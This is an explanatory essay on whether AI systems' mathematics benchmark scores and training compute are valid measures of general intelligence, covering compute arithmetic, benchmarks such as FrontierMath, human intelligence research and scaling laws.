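# Mathematical Ability and Computing Power as Measures of General Intelligence

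## What is being measured, and with what

Researchers, companies and governments often want to know how intelligent an artificial intelligence (AI) system is in general, but no instrument measures that directly, so they use proxies. Two common ones are the system's scores on mathematics and the amount of computation ("compute") its developers used to build it. Whether either is a valid measure of general intelligence depends a good deal on what people mean by the term and what they intend to do with the measurement.

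Mathematical ability is attractive as a measure of intelligence partly because people have long treated mathematical talent as the mark of a good mind. It is also easy to test, since a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and a computer can mark thousands of them quickly. Compute is even easier to measure because it requires no test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 AI models, also links compute to performance. Its overview, *AI scaling*, describes scale as central to the field's progress, with more compute, power and data consistently bringing better performance.

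### How developers make a model

A model, the core of any such system, is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token of English averages 3.94 characters in Meta's Llama 3 family of models.

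In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Meta's engineers used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. Roughly half was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was multilingual text. As the share of mathematics and reasoning shows, developers deliberately train for mathematics, so a mathematics score is never a random sample of what a model can do.

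Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a far smaller set of example requests with good answers, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without example answers, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be another model, but mathematics and coding suit the method well partly because a program can check the final answer.

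### An amount and a speed

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines it as a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two are related in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls the first a stock and the second a flow. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

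The usual abbreviations for the amount and speed of computation, FLOPs and FLOPS respectively, differ only by one capital letter and are easily confused. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reported that many papers used the two interchangeably, and the same confusion has since appeared in writing on law and policy. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of new EU guidance, describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", although the guidance itself, from the European Commission (2025), measures it in FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same mistake. Today's large developers can reach a total of 10^25 FLOP, but a speed of 10^25 FLOP/s would take ten billion chips, each running at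 10^15 FLOP/s.

### One training run, worked through

Take a model of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which is close to the middle-sized Llama 3 model. A simple rule gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the group's database, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. A second pass, backwards through the network, calculates how each parameter should change and takes twice as many operations, which adds 4 FLOP per parameter. The run therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

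How long that takes is a matter of hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, and it is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Dividing the total by that speed gives about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. These inputs are realistic. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and Meta's engineers reached 38–43% utilisation on their largest Llama 3 model.

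The rule agrees well with published figures. For that largest model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the number Meta reports. Chip time provides a rougher check. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 39.3 million H100 hours for training all three sizes of the model. The rule gives about 31 million if each chip delivers the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta measured on its biggest cluster. That shortfall of a fifth seems tolerable, since the rule covers only pre-training and makes no allowance for breakdowns. Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, and for these *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to the active parameters alone.

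Compute is easy to measure mainly for the developers themselves, because outsiders need the inputs for these calculations and many developers do not publish them. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative", meaning it could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 31. For some developers that disclose little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. Comparing scores with compute would be circular for these entries, and Epoch AI warns users to leave them out.

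### Compute after training

Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a question or does a task. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, the figure that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also uses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that makes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so its developer could generate 45 trillion tokens before total inference compute matched training compute.

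A single answer therefore takes little compute, but the amount varies. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of working before it answers uses a hundred times as much compute as one that stops at 1,000, even if both have the same parameters and training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI, found that recent improvements came increasingly from compute at the time of use and from post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most earlier improvements had come from larger pre-training runs.

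Post-training also makes "training compute" ambiguous. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. That assumption is less safe now. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and reports a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute between two successive OpenAI models, o1 and o3. Each token in this stage also takes more compute than in pre-training, about 8 FLOP per parameter, because the model must first generate the attempt (2) and then train on it (6). Grading the attempts adds to this. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of a $2.6 million reinforcement-learning run on the company's larger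 model, training for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Over that run the model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6, with no change in its pre-training compute.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Meta's engineers report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 95.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 68.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-70B* lists the same model at 37% on the hardest level of MATH, where the best model scores 98%. Correct scores for one model's mathematical ability can therefore differ widely depending on the problems used.

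A model's score also depends on how the questions are asked. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same model scored 83.6% when given five solved examples before each question, and 86.0% when given no examples but told to reason step by step. Practice on similar problems matters more. When Meta's engineers added the GSM8K training problems to the last part of pre-training, their smallest model's score on held-out GSM8K problems rose by 24.0%, though their largest model's score hardly changed.

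Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report scores as if they were abilities. He argues that people care whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or teach children, and that a score is only evidence of that. Using a mathematics score as a proxy for general intelligence requires a further inference, from ability in mathematics to ability in everything else, which can fail even when the score measures mathematical ability well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, on which the Llama model scores 125 and an OpenAI model released five days earlier scores 124. On the hardest MATH problems, however, the OpenAI model scores 53% and the Llama model 37%. One pair of models doesn't establish a general pattern, but it shows that a mathematics score and a general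 index can rank models differently.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

The plainest meaning of general intelligence is competence across many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one. Intelligence in this sense depends on what a system can do now, regardless of how it gained the ability. Such competence is hard to combine into a single score. The report calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same systems do very well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Any average therefore depends on which tasks someone chose to include.

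Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean a statistical quantity called the general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of what their scores share. It describes differences across a population of test-takers, so one model tested alone has no general factor, just as one person has no correlation between height and weight. Researchers have run the same statistics on collections of language models, though what the resulting factor measures is disputed. Kearns thinks it is largely a stand-in for model size.

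The third meaning is the ability to learn new tasks. Suppose two students get the same mark in an examination, one after three years of lessons and the other after a weekend with the textbook. Many people would call the second student more intelligent because that student needed less experience to gain the same skill. This definition creates a problem for both proxies that the other definitions do not. A high mathematics score after trillions of tokens of practice is weak evidence of learning ability, and using a lot of computing power in training might even count against a system, as the three years of lessons count against the first student.

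### Five uses for a proxy

A measure can be good enough for one job and useless for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a proxy is valid without saying what for. People put these two to at least five uses:

1. Ranking systems of the same period. A buyer choosing between this month's models needs only the right order. Systems of one period tend to share methods, so an error that inflates every score alike does no harm.
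2. Tracking progress over years. Now the yardstick has to keep its meaning. At its release the Llama model ranked 6th of the 67 models on Epoch AI's index; it now ranks 180th of 247, and nothing about the model has changed. Epoch AI also tracks training compute, which has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, but a FLOP in 2010 and a FLOP today need not buy the same amount of capability.
3. Predicting performance on untested work. Meta's engineers used small training runs to forecast their largest model's score on a science benchmark from its training compute, and they came out only slightly too low. That was a forecast of another test. Real work is harder to predict, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems do in tests before release and how useful or risky they turn out to be.
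4. Declaring human-level generality. A ranking is no help here, however accurate, because the best system of the year may still be far short of a person. The claim needs a fixed point on the scale that corresponds to human ability, across the whole range of things people do.
5. Deciding which systems to inspect. A regulator with limited staff wants a cheap first filter, available early and difficult to cheat, and can live with some false alarms because a closer look will follow. Heim and Koessler defend training compute for this purpose only. They call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they would leave it to later tests of the model to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

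## The case for mathematics as an indicator of general intelligence

People who treat mathematics as a sign of general intelligence rely on two kinds of evidence. Mathematical problems make unusually good test questions for a machine, and people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at many other things.

### Why mathematics makes a good test

Most of what people want from an AI system has no agreed right answer. An expert has to read a legal brief or a business plan to judge it, two experts may disagree, and fluent writing can hide a poor argument. Asterisk's *Automating Math* contrasts this sort of work, which humans judge, with board games such as Go, where automatic feedback shows which strategies succeed. Mathematics is more like Go, because a program can mark the answer and the quality of the writing doesn't affect the mark.

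Proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers, but a program called a proof assistant can check them step by step if they are written in a formal language. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), such systems can verify reasoning and provide automatic feedback on it. Szegedy (2019), in a draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, explains that mathematicians can trust the result because a small, unchanging core called the kernel checks every elementary step, so programmers can add search routines of any complexity without risking correctness. Apart from computer programming, it is hard to think of another demanding subject with comparable automatic checking.

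Blind guessing is nearly useless too. Answers on the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would score 0.1%, compared with 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. Cleverer guessing can work better. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a Google-commissioned study of a Google model, describes a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) about a snail crossing a board with 2,022 hidden monsters. The solver has to find how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of getting across, and the surprising answer is three. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, with completely wrong reasoning every time. On a different problem, it sometimes calculated a few small cases and guessed the general formula from them.

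Defenders can answer that this problem comes from marking only the final answer, and that the IMO gives marks for the proof. That is true, but an olympiad has only six problems a year and expert graders have to read every solution, which removes much of the advantage of easy marking. Formal proofs would restore that advantage if the model can write them.

Mathematics can also test whether a system stays accurate over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and if errors are independent and nobody catches them, a solution of n steps is correct with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, a 10-step solution succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. For the 100-step solution to succeed 90% of the time, the model needs about 99.9% accuracy per step. Long problems can therefore separate systems that look identical on short ones, and a lot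 of valuable work seems to need the same sustained accuracy.

The formula oversimplifies, since solvers can go back and fix mistakes. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which was funded by the model's developer, xAI, found that Grok 4 caught some of its own mistakes but not all. Noticing that an argument has gone wrong is surely part of intelligence too, so self-correction hardly weakens the case.

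Mathematics also offers problems across a very wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI uses a rough scale on which 1 is an easy word problem and 10 is the hardest school competition problem ever set. AIME problems fall between 2 and 6 and IMO problems between 7 and 9. University and research mathematics is harder still, with no known upper limit. Szegedy gives the example of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a natural number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. A child can check that this works for 6 (6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), but no mathematician has proved it for every number.

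Harder problems require more than extra calculation. According to Epoch AI, the harder olympiad problems require abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject instead of working through formulas), creativity and many more steps. None of these seems unique to mathematics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, where they call mathematical reasoning a "precise and demanding lens" on machine intelligence. They argue that it requires using abstract concepts, making formal arguments and applying principles in new contexts, as well as manipulating symbols.

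### Szegedy's route from mathematics to general AI

All of this makes mathematics a good test of mathematical reasoning. In a 2020 paper, Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the much bolder claim that automating mathematics is a promising path to general-purpose reasoning. He gave the argument at length in the 2019 draft.

Szegedy defines mathematical reasoning broadly, as any reasoning from fully precise premises by the rules of logic. This includes checking that a chip design meets its specification and deriving the consequences of a physical model. A system that could learn to reason about any area of mathematics could therefore probably learn to handle any science, once somebody had formalised it.

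Mathematics is a collection of loosely connected fields, each with its own style of argument, and people spend years becoming expert in a few of them. Szegedy says that an engine built for strong results in a particular area is not a general reasoner. He would be convinced by a system that can learn to reason in virtually any area. This standard is much more demanding than a benchmark score, and it is closer to the ability to learn new tasks than to competence at a fixed list of them.

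Much depends on whether somebody has formalised the subject. A manager deciding whether to trust a supplier can usually reason well enough, but nobody has written down the premises, and perhaps nobody could. Formalising is slow even within mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

Szegedy's answer is autoformalization, in which the AI system itself learns to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a machine can check. In the simplest version, a translator turns a textbook statement into several candidate formal statements, and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. The successes become training data. Better reasoning lets the system fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and better translation gives it more mathematics to learn from.

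Szegedy acknowledges that this could go wrong. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop, or weak checks might let mistranslations through, and the system would then train on its own errors. The system might also master one field and never progress to the next. He does not think the success of Go programs proves that the approach will work, because a Go program can practise against itself and always gets a result, whereas a failed proof attempt gives very little indication of what to do differently.

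If the loop did work, the system would have learned to extract precise content from ambiguous human writing, which would clearly be useful outside mathematics. But even sloppy mathematical papers are far more orderly than most human affairs. The argument is decent support for general reasoning about whatever people can state precisely, but how much of intelligence that covers is still a matter of opinion.

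In 2019 Szegedy expected machines to surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and he thought the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician. The mathematical part of that forecast has held up well, although much of the progress since has come from language models trained on ordinary text. Formal proof also played some part. Epoch AI notes that a Google representative has said the company used AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs for a proof assistant, to generate training data for Deep Think.

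One objection is that "human-level" mathematics is hard to define. The newsletter essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a sceptical reply to Szegedy, points out that if the standard is a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, then nearly all human mathematicians fall short of it. The essay also cites Jean-Michel Kantor's challenge of whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes. That is a different achievement from proving a conjecture that someone else has posed. Epoch AI concedes that its evaluation provides little evidence of whether a model can make interesting conjectures or apply a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one.

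### Mathematics and general intelligence in people

Psychologists call the general factor in human test scores g. The largest study here linking g to school mathematics is *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007), which followed more than 70,000 English children. The children took a test of cognitive ability at 11, from which the researchers extracted g, and sat national examinations in 25 subjects at 16. Of these subjects, g predicted mathematics best, accounting for 58.6% of the variance (the spread of results between pupils), compared with 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. The square roots of these figures give correlations of about 0.77, 0.69 and 0.43.

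Because the ability test came five years before the examinations, last-minute revision can't explain the link between them. But the link is not much weaker for English than for mathematics, and g contributed to success in all 25 subjects. Using mathematics as a proxy also means reasoning backwards from the examination result to g, and about two-fifths of the variance in mathematics results is unrelated to g. Presumably teaching, effort and interest account for some of that variance.

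Frey and Detterman (2004), in *Scholastic Assessment or g?*, examined whether the SAT, an American university entrance test with a mathematical and a verbal part, is effectively an intelligence test. In a national survey, 917 people had taken both the SAT and a ten-part military aptitude battery, and their SAT scores correlated at 0.82 with the g extracted from the battery.

In a second sample, of about 100 students at a private university, SAT scores correlated only 0.48 with Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of nonverbal reasoning. But nearly all of those students had high SAT scores, and a narrow range of scores reduces a correlation. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 0.72. A later review, *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* (Frey, 2019), reports correlations between the SAT and intelligence of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the sample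 and the definition of intelligence.

But these figures are for the whole SAT, half of which is verbal. When Frey and Detterman separated the two parts, the result depended on the sample. In the survey data, using separate scores predicted g no better than using the total. Among the university students, each extra SAT point in mathematics added 0.095 to predicted IQ, while each verbal point subtracted 0.003. This may reflect the choice of Raven's, which measures nonverbal reasoning. An earlier study they cite, by Brodnick and Ree, found the opposite order, with general-factor loadings of 0.80 for the verbal part and 0.70 for the mathematical part. So the SAT evidence supports academic tests in general better than it supports mathematics in particular.

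The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented people since it began in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it selected most of them by giving the SAT to children of about 12 or 13. Because the test was meant for much older pupils, it was hard enough to separate the exceptional children from the very good ones.

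*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014) reports on two of the study's groups, totalling 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. They had also published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles. These rates are far above what one would expect of the general population. The lawyers and executives are perhaps the most interesting cases, because they succeeded in careers that are not especially mathematical. But because the comparison is with the general population, it can't show that mathematical talent at 13 is a better sign of later success than equally rare talent in something else.

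Defenders can also cite Frey, who reports that coaching raises SAT scores only modestly, so a high score is difficult to get without high ability. Practice on similar problems helped Meta's smallest Llama 3 model much more, which is one reason to doubt that the human correlations carry over to machines.

### People who break the pattern

Some people are far better or worse at numbers than at everything else. Calculating prodigies can multiply very long numbers in their heads, and some have shown no unusual ability in any other area. People with dyscalculia, a specific learning disability, have persistent trouble with numbers and arithmetic but may have normal or high general intelligence.

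Gifted children can also have uneven abilities. The review *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study by Benbow and Minor of 144 thirteen-year-olds who were precocious in mathematics, verbal reasoning or both. The verbally gifted did better on verbal tests and general knowledge, while the mathematically gifted were stronger in nonverbal reasoning, associative memory and spatial ability.

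Defenders have a fairly good reply. Rapid calculation is a small and untypical part of mathematics, and pocket calculators do it better than any prodigy but are not considered intelligent. An olympiad problem, which needs a proof, would be a fairer test. Dyscalculia shows that a low mathematics score is weak evidence of low intelligence, but the claim about AI systems is that high scores indicate high intelligence. A correlation of 0.77 also allows for exceptions.

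This last point is less of a problem for a school than for someone assessing an AI system, because exceptions among 70,000 pupils have little effect on the overall pattern. A single AI system may itself be an exception, and a machine that performs trillions of operations a second has at least something in common with a calculating prodigy.

### From school sums to open problems

AI researchers have moved to a harder benchmark each time models came close to full marks on the previous one. The table gives one past score for each benchmark. The two Llama scores come from Meta, and the rest come from Epoch AI's studies of Deep Think and Grok 4.

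| Benchmark | Problems | Form of answer | Past score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | Number | 95.1%, Llama 3 70B (2024) |
| MATH | School competition problems | Short answer | 68.0%, Llama 3 70B (2024) |
| AIME, HMMT and OTIS Mock AIME | Medium-hard competition problems | Short answer | 88%, Grok 4 (2025) |
| IMO | Among the hardest school competition problems | Proof | 83%, unreleased Google and OpenAI systems (2025) |
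| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Advanced undergraduate to early-career research | Short answer | 29%, Deep Think (2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Exceptionally hard research-level problems | Short answer | 10%, Deep Think (2025) |

AI models improved very quickly on the AIME and similar contests. A year before Grok 4, they could solve only the easiest of these problems. By the time of Epoch AI's study, models had between them solved all but 4 of the 105 problems. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier xAI model, Grok 3 Beta, scored 83.9% on the 2024 AIME, which would have placed it in the top 2.5% of human participants.

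It is less clear that the models and the participants were showing the same ability. Competitors have limited time, so they do best by spotting the right approach at once. One AIME problem involves finding where a parabola crosses a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. A sharp student notices that the rotation has the same effect as reflecting the parabola in a certain line, and that the crossing point must lie on that line, which leaves an easy equation. Most models instead applied the general formula for rotation and worked through a fourth-degree equation, though Deep Think was more inclined to look for the insight. Both methods are correct, and Epoch AI sees merit in the longer one, which is often safer. But the human score is partly a measure of insight, and the same score from a model may largely measure its ability to carry out long calculations.

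The rules of the test also affect the score. One of the four unsolved problems was to count certain triples of whole numbers, which is hard by hand but easy with a short computer program. xAI had published AIME scores obtained with programming tools, and Epoch AI recommends ignoring them. On the 2025 IMO, independent graders first gave Grok 4 only 12%, partly because many of its responses were answers without proof. With a different prompt, it got 21%.

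Epoch AI created FrontierMath to stay ahead of improving models. The original benchmark had 350 newly written problems, all but twelve of them private, with answers that a program can check but a solver can't easily guess. Epoch AI also wanted to test creativity, so it had the Tier 1–3 problem writers rate each problem from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it needed. Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the creativity rating made little difference (−0.09). Epoch AI suspects that knowledge and creativity are partly interchangeable, since a solver who has absorbed the whole literature has less to invent. If so, the early gains on FrontierMath came mainly from better knowledge and more reliable computation.

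*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, in September 2026. It reports that the model then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

Two details complicate that result. First, the test used a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI issued in June 2026 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Machine checking is only as reliable as the answer key, and good keys are evidently hard to write at this level. Second, OpenAI funded the benchmark, and at the time of the Deep Think study it had the statements and solutions of 30 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. Having access to them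 does not mean that OpenAI trained on them. If its access has not widened, OpenAI lacked the solutions to at least 13 of the 43 problems, and Astra must have solved nearly all of those too.

Open problems go beyond FrontierMath and have no answer key. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If most of them are correct, they are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any benchmark score. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check them. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, but OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

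Lean can do most of the checking when a formal proof exists. It verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

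## The case for training compute as a measure of model intelligence

Measuring training compute requires only arithmetic with parameters and tokens, not an examiner or an answer key. In *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that the total is also informative about intelligence, though he deliberately keeps the claim narrow.

Barak compares training compute, measured in FLOP, to money. Dollars are an imperfect measure of wealth because they leave out things like future earnings and are hard to compare across countries or decades, but within one place and time, more dollars generally mean more wealth. Similarly, he says that among models that share an architecture and follow the best current practice for scaling up compute and data, the one with more training compute is more intelligent. The architecture he has in mind is the Transformer,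 the network design behind nearly all current language models. He isn't looking for a scale to rank people, elephants and GPT-4, and he thinks compute is probably a better measure than IQ tests designed for humans.

One reader objected that scaling up compute on a hashmap, a simple table for looking up stored items, won't produce intelligence. That is surely right, and it is why Barak restricts the claim to one architecture. But the restriction also makes the claim harder to test. A dollar is itself wealth, whereas a FLOP is an input that a developer may have used badly. Barak allows for this by counting only "load-bearing" training steps, roughly the ones that helped. If people can decide afterwards that a disappointing model's steps weren't load-bearing, no result could count against the claim. It needs a standard of good practice fixed before anyone sees how the model performs.

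### The comparison with brains

Barak supports the claim with an analogy from biology, where he treats the neuron as the local unit of intelligence. He says that within the genus *Homo*, species with bigger brains were, to a first approximation, more intelligent.

A reader objected that Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours, that Cro-Magnons had bigger ones, and that the chart in the post left out the small-brained *Homo naledi*. The reader also claimed that brain size varies widely among living people without correlating with intelligence, and concluded that structure must matter too. Barak replied that the chart wasn't his own, that nobody can now find out whether we were more intelligent than Neanderthals, and that his argument about FLOP was probably sounder than the one about brains.

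The reader seems to have been wrong about living people. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people with bigger brains have a higher IQ on average. It also reports that the number of neurons in the cortex predicts animal intelligence better than brain size does. Crows and parrots, for example, are very clever and have tiny brains full of tiny neurons. So brain size is only a proxy for the quantity Barak names. The analogy is weak evidence either way, and he hardly needs it, because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and compare the results, which they can't do with extinct humans.

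### How much of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training

Barak also estimates that pre-training accounts for more than 99.9% of a model's training steps, and perhaps as much as 99.9999%. He concludes that the pre-trained model holds more than 99.9% of the intelligence. He compares it to a forklift, which supplies all the strength but needs a driver, which fine-tuning provides.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the estimate, because a training stage's share of the cost need not match its share of the result. Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning run, for example, raised its model's coding score considerably without any more pre-training. Barak answers such cases by distinguishing a model's usefulness from its intelligence. He accepts that fine-tuning makes an enormous difference to usefulness, and that small, well-tuned models can compete with models that had roughly 100 times the training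 compute.

That may be true, but it makes FLOP harder to defend as a measure. Checking FLOP against intelligence requires looking at what models can do, which is largely what makes them useful. If general intelligence means competence across many tasks, there is little difference between intelligence and usefulness.

The estimate is also out of date, because developers now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning. Barak partly anticipated this in 2023, when he noted that Go programs had surpassed human play by generating their own games and learning from the best ones. He said he didn't know what would count as winning for a language model in general. Mathematics and coding have since provided a partial answer, because a program can check the results.

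### The historical argument

Barak's view belongs to an older tradition. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation have ended up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He argues that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

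The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. This dismayed the researchers who had spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course some 20 years later, adding learning from self-play to search. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods that used much more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers likewise replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn.

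*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), adds that the basic methods of deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks) existed in the 1980s but only became effective in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and better chips. This is closer to the evidence Barak needs, because the method stayed roughly constant while the compute changed.

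Still, the history shows which kind of method works best over decades, and is little evidence of which of two models is more intelligent. The 1997 chess program used an enormous amount of computation and could only play chess. It also did much of that computation during its games, so it is evidence for inference compute as much as for training compute. Sutton also doesn't regard today's language models as the fulfilment of his lesson. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, presents him as thinking they are a dead end. In Patel's reconstruction of the position, such models can't learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will fix that.

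### Scaling laws

A scaling law replaces the general lesson with a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero.

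If the model is the right size for the compute and there is plenty of data, the result is a power law:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the details of the experiment. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the corresponding laws for model size and data, where each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent.

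Two other findings support Barak's argument more than the formula does. First, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size, so within the Transformer family it seems reasonable to ignore such details and count FLOP. Second, Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on the original kind of text, so the extra compute improved prediction of English in general.

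A law of this form must eventually fail, because text is partly unpredictable and so no model can reach zero loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to break down at or before about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Meta used 44 times that amount of compute to train its largest Llama 3 model.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

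loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even that predictor couldn't always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. These two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E stays constant.

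Their published coefficients were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Most of the misfit came from rounding the coefficients for publication. The rest came from the fitting software stopping too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

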